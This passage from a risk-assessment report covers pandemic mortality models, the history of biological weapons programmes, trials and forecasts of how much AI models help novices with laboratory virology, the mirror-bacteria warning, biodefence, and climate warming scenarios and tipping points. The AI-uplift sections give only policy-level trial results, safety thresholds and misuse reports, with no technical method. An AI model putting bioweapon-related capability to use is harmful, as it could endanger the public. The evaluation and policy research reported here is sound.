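A second approach simulates epidemics instead of fitting a curve to past ones. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a 2023 working paper by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues since published in a World Bank volume, modelled the coming year 100,000 times. The simulations cover the spread of influenza viruses and new coronaviruses through today's population, accounting for travel, medical care and public health measures.

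| Deaths, at least | Share of humanity | Chance per year | Chance per century, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | 6.3% | nearly 100% |
| 10 million | 0.13% | 4.2% | 99% |
| 25 million | 0.3% | 2.6% | 93% |
| 100 million | 1.3% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 220 million | 2.8% | 0.1% | 10% |

The average is 2.5 million deaths a year, though most years would have almost none. Events with more than 50 million deaths make up 1.4% of the simulated epidemics but 68% of the deaths.

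In this model, a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting in any year, about three times the chance under the corrected power law. The chance of a pandemic that kills at least as large a share of people as the 1918 pandemic did depends on how many died then. It is about 0.4% per year if 32 million died and about 0.1% if 50 million died. The estimate of 0.25% from Marani and colleagues falls between the two, so a range of 10–33% per century covers both methods.

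The methods disagree much more about pandemics worse than the one in 1918. As the death toll rises from 110 to 220 million, the chance falls by 80% in the simulations but by only 40% under the power law. Extrapolating the power law gives a chance of about 0.07% a year, or 7% per century, for a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity in three years. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolated further and expected a pandemic that killed most of humanity about once in 12,000 years or less.

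Neither method has data at that scale. The 7% figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the pattern from an era without antibiotics or modern vaccines extends to epidemics far larger than any since 1600. Madhav and colleagues admit that their assumptions about how people respond might fail in an extreme pandemic. Governments might impose much stricter controls than those in the model, or society might collapse, raising the toll far above the model's estimates. The model's margins of error cover only chance variation between simulated years.

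Both methods also leave out some diseases. Marani and colleagues excluded ongoing epidemics, including HIV. Madhav and colleagues excluded bacteria, insect-borne diseases and pathogens unknown to science, as HIV once was, and therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound.

### Why disease has rarely ended a large population

Infectious disease has contributed to only about 4% of known species extinctions since 1500. Disease has difficulty eliminating large, widespread populations, and humans have some additional protection.

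People's immune systems differ because of inheritance and past infections, so a disease that kills one person may barely harm another. But when a pathogen is completely new, nobody has protection from earlier exposure. The epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas after 1492 show how much this lack of protection matters.

Distance also protects people. In 1918 American Samoa kept infected ships out and recorded no influenza deaths, while nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost more than a fifth of its population. This protection is weaker now that aircraft reach nearly everywhere and remote places depend on imports. COVID-19 reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020.

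When people see others dying, they avoid contact, and governments close schools and borders. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which COVID-19 without any restrictions would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. But people can respond only to a danger they know about. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised it in 1981, and governments sometimes hide the figures. Shayo and Karlinsky found that 62 countries underreported COVID-19 deaths, and that underreporting was worse where few institutions could restrain the government. Many people also cannot stay at home because they have to deliver food or keep the power on.

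Pathogens need living hosts. As people recover with immunity or die, each infected person meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. If each case would infect two others in a population with no immunity, the epidemic starts to shrink once half the population is immune. A disease that kills its hosts quickly also gives them less time to pass it on, which can favour milder strains. This protection is unreliable because it depends on when the host dies. HIV can spread for years before it kills, so milder strains have little advantage, and the Delta variant of COVID-19 was more lethal than earlier strains. A pathogen that also lives in animals can survive without people. Plague persists in rodents, and a fungus has wiped out dozens of frog and toad species since the 1970s partly because other species carry it without dying.

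### What modern life changes

Travel has shortened the time available to contain an outbreak. In 2003 one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, a coronavirus disease. Six of them took international flights, and within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Dense cities give a disease more people to infect, and hunting, deforestation and intensive livestock farming bring more people into contact with animal viruses. Madhav and colleagues cite evidence that outbreaks of some dangerous animal viruses are growing exponentially in number and size. War also makes outbreaks harder to control, as it did with the Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018.

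Medicine, by contrast, reduces deaths from pandemics. Most people who died of influenza in 1918 probably also had bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics can now treat. Scientists can identify a new virus within weeks, and the first COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year. Even so, excess deaths from the pandemic peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, after vaccination had begun, because many countries got their doses late and the virus had become more lethal. Access to care would also affect death rates in future pandemics. Madhav and colleagues expect the age-adjusted yearly death rate from respiratory pandemics to be nearly five times as high in sub-Saharan Africa as in the North Atlantic region.

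The evidence suggests new diseases now emerge more often but each infected person is less likely to die, at least where hospitals keep working. It is uncertain which effect is larger. Madhav and colleagues think the risk over the coming decades is probably higher than their constant rate implies, but their estimates don't account for future improvements in vaccines or surveillance. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician interviewed by Bender in *What would happen if a pandemic killed 10 percent of humans?*, thinks any future pandemic is unlikely to match the toll of the Black Death.

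### What 200,000 years of survival can show

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to limit the chance of extinction from all natural hazards, including disease. As with the years since 1945 without a nuclear war, the method rules out any constant rate that would make the record very unlikely. Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the paper rules that rate out. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would be 10%, so the true rate is probably lower. Over a century, these two rates give a 0.7% and a 0.1% chance of extinction. Counting the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the 0.1% to about 0.01%.

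The record could still mislead, because only survivors can look back on it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that survivors of a very dangerous world would usually find a short record. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, and the ability to study the past typically took a million years to develop, the few lineages that developed it in time would mostly have done so within a thousand years or so. In their main model, allowing for this effect raises the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The limits would not hold if scientific ability needed a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, but the researchers consider this implausible because evolution and culture both involve chance.

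Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that the calculation assumes the risk has stayed constant or fallen, although the population exposed to it has changed completely. A lethal disease 50,000 years ago might have killed one isolated group and left no archaeological trace, whereas the same disease could now reach every continent. Baum concludes that the long record is compatible even with a high present chance of extinction from a natural pandemic. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly concede this by excluding risks that modern technology has increased and mentioning the faster spread of disease as a borderline case.

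We can learn even less from the record about collapse. Baum puts the age of civilisation at about 10,000 years, and today's global economy is far younger. Hunter-gatherers had no supply chains for a pandemic to break, and lasting neurological damage to many survivors could disable a complex society without showing up in ancient bones. For an event that has not happened in n years, Baum uses 1/(3n) as a rough estimate of its annual chance. With 200,000 years, that gives 1 in 600,000. With the 75 years or so of mass air travel, it gives 1 in 225, or 36% per century, which is high only because the record is short.

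Baum's objection is strong for collapse but weaker for extinction, because a pathogen would have to reach and kill people in every remote settlement, despite differences in immunity and attempts to hide from it. Steamships and railways already connected most of the world in 1918, when influenza spread almost everywhere but killed no more than about 6% of humanity. Baum also thinks that pandemics able to threaten collapse are rarer than those that kill 0.1% of humanity. An older study put the annual chance of a pandemic that size at 1.6%, but Madhav and colleagues now put it at 4.5%, which raises the upper limit on the annual chance of one that threatens collapse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give no such limit for biological warfare, which no earlier generation faced in its modern form.

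## How hard a biological attack is, on the public evidence

As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever started a pandemic on purpose, so researchers cannot estimate the chance of one from past cases, as they partly can for natural pandemics. They have a short record of weapons programmes and attacks, most of which killed few people, and a growing number of experiments and forecasts on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will change that.

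### What past programmes and attacks achieved

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It signed the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, then secretly expanded the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until the early 1990s. Nobody has shown that it used the weapons in a war. The deaths the programme is known to have caused came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

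Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that only the American and Soviet programmes succeeded in developing biological weapons, and then only to a limited degree. A new Soviet institute staffed by leading virologists took about five years to learn the work, even with help from experienced colleagues. American scientists told her they had needed about two decades. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a factory in Kazakhstan that received detailed instructions for an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it. The factory still needed five years, and help on site from the designers, to produce the weapon.

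Japan's record complicates the claim that only two states succeeded. Its army spread disease in China before and during the Second World War, and estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Historians cannot reliably separate these deaths from deaths in epidemics that war and displacement would have caused anyway. Japan's crude programme may still have killed more people than the two advanced ones, but it was part of an invasion and its victims had little medical care.

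Groups without a state behind them have done much less harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, none of which is known to have killed anyone. It then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Later studies mostly attribute its biological failures to a lack of practical experience and a secretive hierarchy that was bad at recognising its own mistakes.

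The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of professional experience, which supports the view that skill matters but also shows that the need for skill does not stop people who already have it. The toll stayed low partly because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another.

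Accidents may have done more damage than attacks. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 after two decades killed an estimated 700,000 people, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually minor, and warns that AI could lead more people with little safety training to attempt ambitious experiments.

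### The argument over hands-on skill

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the slow progress of past programmes to their dependence on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Some of it is held by teams rather than individuals, and tends to disappear when the team's members separate. It is especially hard to build up in secret programmes, because secrecy hinders learning. A weapon also has to pass through several stages of development that need different specialists, so a tool that speeds up one stage may do little for the whole project.

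She describes asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. At first he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he kept adding skills and people the terrorists would need, until he concluded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

Kathleen Vogel, of Arizona State University, similarly complains that people who assess biological threats concentrate on AI technology and neglect how humans and machines work together. Both researchers think warnings about each new technology have paid too little attention to its users. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces similar warnings back to the 1980s.

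Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and others reply that the number of capable people keeps growing, because work that once required a leading laboratory becomes routine for trained students. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that security specialists rely too much on other people's inexperience. They draw on some 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

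The two sides are partly talking about different things. State programmes wanted weapons that an army could store and use predictably, and their long delays are good evidence of how hard that is. Esvelt's main worry is an epidemic, which armies mostly had reason to avoid because it could spread to their own side, so the failures of state programmes are weaker evidence about that danger. Aum's failures are better evidence, but they come from one sect more than thirty years ago.

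Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks remain extremely rare, although the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year. It is hard to tell whether most of these people still could not carry out an attack or almost none of them want to. A tool that teaches the necessary skills could be very dangerous if lack of skill is the main limit, whereas if the main limit is that hardly anyone wants to attack, it would still raise the risk, but from a very low level.

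### What trials of AI assistance have found

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's ability to complete a task compared with having only ordinary sources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of it. The researchers randomly split 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups of about equal size. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) from three companies. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that stood in for part of the work of making a virus.

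Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

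The trial is weak evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. Its designers had expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and no one had to combine the tasks into one project. But 40% of the people with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, so people more practised at using AI might have gained more.

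Tacit knowledge does not fully explain the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Hong and colleagues had judged that 56 of the 60 AI users who began one task chose suitable materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan, and the others often lacked one because the models had given wrong advice. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do with a workable plan, since those who had one may also have been more able.

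Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Their reanalysis is a good reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeats the trial, but it does not measure that effect. Their finding about newer models is based on the advice the models give, not on people using that advice in a laboratory.

AI has generally helped people more in written and computer-based tests than in laboratory tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials since 2023. In one, 57 novices answered computer-based biology questions about four times as accurately with AI as without it. Two laboratory trials, with eight and ten people, were too small to be conclusive. One found no evidence that AI helped, and the other found a slight trend in favour of AI.

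The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later trial that used a newer model but involved no laboratory work. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical project with the help of either Reflection's model, Beam, or another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither offered material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included an extreme result. Comparing two models also gives little evidence of how much either adds to ordinary sources. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

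Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts them by the help they could give with chemical and biological weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of two thresholds, which concerns existing weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which concerns new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. These thresholds determine which safeguards a company applies and are not estimates of the probability of an attack.

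*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had asked its AI model, Claude, for help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Five cases among a very large number of users cannot show how common such attempts are, because a company can report only the ones it notices. Asking for help also falls far short of carrying out an attack.

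The laboratory evidence is getting old. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. He notes that companies released four leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and he argues that researchers should run such trials about twice a year. He also wants trials with experienced teams working on new problems, which would be harder to design. Until someone runs those, the evidence will mostly cover inexperienced people.

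### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

No trial can give the yearly chance of an epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

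Most participants did not expect AI to pass that test until after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts had updated as they said they would, their forecast would then have risen to 1.5%. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels had different members, so the comparison is rough, but people probably overstate how much a test result will change their minds.

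Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their epidemic forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast of an epidemic fell to 0.2%. The respondents expected success with AI to reach only 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

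Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, estimates a 0.15% yearly chance that a biological attack by an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. The model starts from the number of people in the world who could engineer a virus, which Righetti puts at about 89,000. It then applies the share who would try in any year, the share whom nobody would stop and the 20% chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic. If AI made another 10% of science graduates capable and also helped with planning, the number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to about 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, to 1.0%, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people would be less likely to try than trained biologists.

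| Source | Event | Chance per year at present | If AI gives much more help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, all forecasters | The same, or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by one person or a very small group | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
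| Righetti's eleven reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The figures agree less than they appear to. The first two rows include laboratory accidents and attacks by states, while Righetti's model leaves out both, so similar figures reflect different views of how dangerous individuals are. Righetti also drew on survey forecasts, so the estimates are not independent. Opinions within each group vary widely. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

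Each estimate also has its own weakness. Only about 3% of the experts invited by the Forecasting Research Institute completed its survey, and people who worry about the subject may have been more willing to spend hours on it. The least certain input to Righetti's model is how many people would attempt an attack. The model assumes that about one in three million trained laboratory biologists would do so each year, and there are too few past cases to check this. Its higher figure also depends on a large rise in the number of capable people, but Hong and colleagues found no such rise with the AI models of mid-2025.

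The historical record is little help in choosing between the forecasts. The chance of going 80 years without a human-caused epidemic above the threshold is 79% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 30% if it is 1.5%. If the 1977 influenza came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, there has already been one such epidemic since 1945, a rate of about 1.2% a year. That would suggest that accidents deserve more of the attention that now goes to attackers.

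### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread with few natural enemies. They thought that nobody could make such an organism for at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

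Some of the scientists who signed the warning had hoped to create mirror cells themselves but gave up the goal. Researchers and policymakers discussed limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The main disagreement is about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine and cannot reproduce, and some chemists fear that a broad ban would block drugs to prevent a distant danger. The scale of the danger is also uncertain because nobody has a mirror organism to study, so the warning relies on what scientists know about mirror-image molecules and ordinary immune systems.

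If the warning is right, much of the reassurance that natural pandemics offer would not apply to mirror bacteria. Differences in immune systems would protect fewer people, and the harm could extend to crops and wildlife. But building such an organism takes a decade of advanced research, which gives governments and funders time to prevent it, and the people closest to the work were the first to raise the alarm.

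### What defences are for

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) group defences by purpose in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. Prevention keeps dangerous materials and assistance away from people who would misuse them. Detection gives early notice of an outbreak, whatever its source. Attribution establishes who was responsible, so that a government cannot expect to attack in secret. Readiness and response provide vaccines, treatment and staff, and resilience keeps hospitals, industry and supplies working during an outbreak. Most of this would help just as much against a natural pandemic, so the spending can be justified without settling how likely an attack is.

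Researchers disagree most about prevention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls and on-site inspections under the 1972 treaty, which still has no verification system. She argues that even the prospect of an inspection can make a secret programme stop work or move. She thinks governments should not regulate AI on the basis of worst cases. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, likewise complain that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical.

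Righetti argues that companies should build safeguards before trials show an urgent need, because safeguards take months to develop and become more effective with use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median forecast of the risk was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to check customers and orders. But safeguards on the leading models do little if someone can get similar help from an unprotected one.

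Governments have begun to fund the use of AI for defence. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), Britain's new laboratory has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments.

### How far 100,000 deaths is from a threat to civilisation

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a disaster, but COVID-19 killed about 220 times as many without causing any country to collapse. Righetti's central estimate for an attack that grew into an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Even the top of that range is about 0.1% of the people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is about 8,300 times the 100,000 deaths used in the epidemic forecasts.

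As a rough guide, if human-caused epidemics followed the power law that Marani and colleagues found for natural ones, about one in 600 of those that killed 100,000 people would go on to kill 830 million. A 0.3% chance per year of the smaller event would then mean a 0.0005% chance per year of the larger one, or about 0.05% per century.

That figure could be far too low, because the natural pattern reflects pathogens that nobody designed to do harm, or too high, because the pattern predates modern medicine. The forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% therefore cannot be used as the chance of a global catastrophe. That chance depends mostly on how much worse a pathogen could be than natural ones, and there is very little public evidence on that.

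## How much warming is possible, and how likely the extreme end is

The world is already about 1.4 °C warmer than it was in 1850–1900. How much warmer it will get is uncertain, and depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much carbon dioxide the land and oceans absorb, how strongly the climate responds to the gases that stay in the air, and whether parts of the climate system pass tipping points.

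Emissions and the climate's response to them contribute about equally to the uncertainty about warming this century. Governments can influence only the emissions. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran each one through 841 versions of a simple climate model, which differ in how strongly the climate responds. Median warming in 2100 was 1.6 °C in the lowest scenario and 3.3 °C in the highest, a gap of 1.7 °C. In the scenario that continues today's policies, 90% of the results fell between 2.2 and 3.9 °C, also a gap of 1.7 °C.

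### Where current policies lead

In September 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projected median warming of about 2.6 °C by 2100 under current policies, according to ESG Today's *Goal to Limit Climate Change to 1.5°C Out of Reach*. UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report in October put the figure at 2.8 °C, or 2.6 °C if countries carried out their climate pledges in full. The title of RTL Today's *2.6°C guaranteed* (2026) is misleading, because neither figure is guaranteed.

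UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* had also projected 2.8 °C under current policies, but 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries met their pledges. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the 2026 report, blamed the worse outlook on the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and on upward revisions of past emissions.

Hausfather's median estimate of warming under current policies is 2.9 °C. Part of the 0.3 °C difference from UNEP's figures may arise because modellers extend policies beyond 2030 in different ways, but the difference is small beside the range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C. None of these figures is a forecast of what governments will do. Climate policies have generally become stronger over the past two decades, though the United States has weakened its own.

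Greenhouse gas emissions were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. They have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. UNEP's executive summary, in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that five more years at the current level would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and 0.1 °C to peak warming, or roughly 0.5 °C per trillion tonnes. In the highest new scenario, emissions between 2024 and 2100 total about 3.8 trillion tonnes, which at that rate would add 1.9 °C to the present 1.4 °C. The resulting 3.3 °C matches Hausfather's result.

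The lowest levels of warming are becoming harder to achieve. In UNEP's most ambitious scenario, warming has a two-thirds chance of peaking at no more than 1.7 to 1.8 °C, and about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the latest pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%. The scenario also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years of emissions at the present rate.

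### The end of the old worst case

Until recently, many of the most alarming climate projections used a scenario called SSP5-8.5. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions rise to about 126 billion tonnes a year by 2100, roughly three times today's level, and warming reaches about 4.7 °C. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions that high "implausible" because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly than the scenario assumed.

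In the new High scenario from van Vuuren and colleagues, governments abandon climate policies, countries compete instead of cooperating, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper. Emissions reach about 55 billion tonnes a year in 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues expected their scenarios to produce up to almost 3.5 °C of warming by then. Hausfather's median for High is 3.3 °C, with a 90% range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, notes in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

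Hausfather attributes about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C gap in projected warming between SSP5-8.5 and current policies to progress in cutting emissions. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely future, although many people treated it as one.

Emissions could exceed those in the High scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe plausibility as a subjective judgement and accept that the future could fall outside their range. They also left out the economic effects of warming, which would be greatest in the hottest scenarios. The High scenario would require burning more fossil fuel than companies can now extract profitably, but less than geologists think exists.

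Stopping at 2100 also makes the extreme end look less likely than it is, because warming continues afterwards in both scenarios.

| Scenario | Median in 2100 | Chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 | Chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 | Chance of passing 5 °C by 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (current policies continue) | 2.9 °C | about 3% | about 25% | not reported |
| High (governments abandon climate policies) | 3.3 °C | a little over 10% | about 60% | about 20% |

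The figures come from Hausfather, except for the chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 in the High scenario, which is interpolated from his range. If emissions in the Medium scenario continued beyond 2150, the chance of passing 4 °C would eventually reach about 50%.

Each of these chances assumes a particular scenario, and Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately gave the scenarios no probabilities. If High had a 10% chance of happening, it would contribute about 2 percentage points to the overall chance of passing 5 °C by 2150. If it had a 30% chance, it would contribute about 6 points, with the same assumptions about how the climate responds to emissions.

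### From carbon dioxide to eventual warming

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Each doubling has about the same effect, because every extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before. If S is the sensitivity and C the concentration in parts per million (ppm), then:

eventual warming = S × log2(C / 280)

The 280 is the concentration in ppm before industrialisation. The logarithm is the number of doublings from that level, so it equals 1 at 560 ppm and 2 at 1,120 ppm. At 700 ppm it is log2(2.5), or about 1.32, so a sensitivity of 3 °C gives about 4.0 °C of eventual warming, and a sensitivity of 4.5 °C about 5.9 °C.

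The High scenario would bring the concentration of carbon dioxide close to 700 ppm. Every 7.8 billion tonnes that stays in the air raises the concentration by 1 ppm. If 60% of the 3.8 trillion tonnes emitted in this scenario stayed there, the concentration would rise from about 420 ppm in 2024 to roughly 715 ppm in 2100.

That share is uncertain. Land and oceans now absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit, and scientists expect them to absorb a smaller share as the world warms. Most earlier simulations gave every model the same carbon dioxide concentrations, which hid this uncertainty. The new simulations start from emissions, and each model that can calculate how much carbon stays in the air does so. In the High scenario, the concentration in 2100 would be about 665 ppm if half the emissions stayed in the air and 765 ppm if 70% did. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, eventual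 warming would be 3.7 °C in the first case and 4.3 °C in the second.

Sensitivity makes a much larger difference. The models Hausfather used have a median sensitivity of 3 °C and a 90% range of 2.0 to 5.1 °C, in line with the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. At 700 ppm, a sensitivity of 2 °C gives 2.6 °C of eventual warming, and one of 5 °C gives 6.6 °C. The range is wide mainly because scientists do not know exactly how clouds will respond. The upper end is particularly hard to rule out because pollution particles have hidden an uncertain amount of the warming so far.

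Warming by 2100 would be well below the eventual figure, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm and draws heat from the surface in the meantime. The IPCC estimates that if carbon dioxide rose steadily and doubled in 70 years, the world would be about 1.8 °C warmer when it doubled and eventually about 3 °C warmer. The formula leaves out methane and other gases, which add some warming by 2100.

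Reaching 700 ppm would also not make the eventual figure inevitable. The formula assumes that the concentration stays there, which would require continued emissions. If emissions fell to zero, land and oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, and models suggest that this would roughly cancel the delayed warming.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which change in part of the climate system becomes largely self-sustaining. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the evidence to estimate the thresholds and how long each change would take. The table gives their central estimates, with ranges in brackets.

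| Part of the climate system | Threshold | Time for the change | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | Sea level rises by about 7 m |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | Sea level rises by about 3 m |
| Sudden local thaw of frozen northern soils | 1.5 °C (1–2.3) | 200 years (100–300) | Adds a little warming |
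| Sinking of cold water south of Greenland | 1.8 °C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years (5–50) | Cools the North Atlantic region |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) | Adds up to 0.2 °C; less rain in South America |
| Widespread collapse of frozen soils | 4 °C (3–6) | 50 years (10–300) | Adds 0.2–0.4 °C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) | Cools Europe and shifts tropical rain |
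| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 °C (4.5–8.7) | 20 years (10–100) | Adds about 0.6 °C |

The present warming of 1.4 °C is within the range for the first four and at the edge of the range for the Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water north. The ranges are wide because no one has observed these changes from start to finish, so the estimates depend on models and evidence from the distant past. Continued clearing of the forest would also lower the Amazon's threshold.

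Most of these changes would affect sea level or rainfall more than the world's average temperature. Thawing soils and a dying Amazon would release carbon, but by these estimates they would together add no more than about 0.6 °C. The collapse of the Atlantic circulation would lower the global average by about 0.5 °C, but it would also deprive some farmers of rain. On this evidence, tipping points could raise warming from 3.5 °C to 4 °C, but not to 6 °C.

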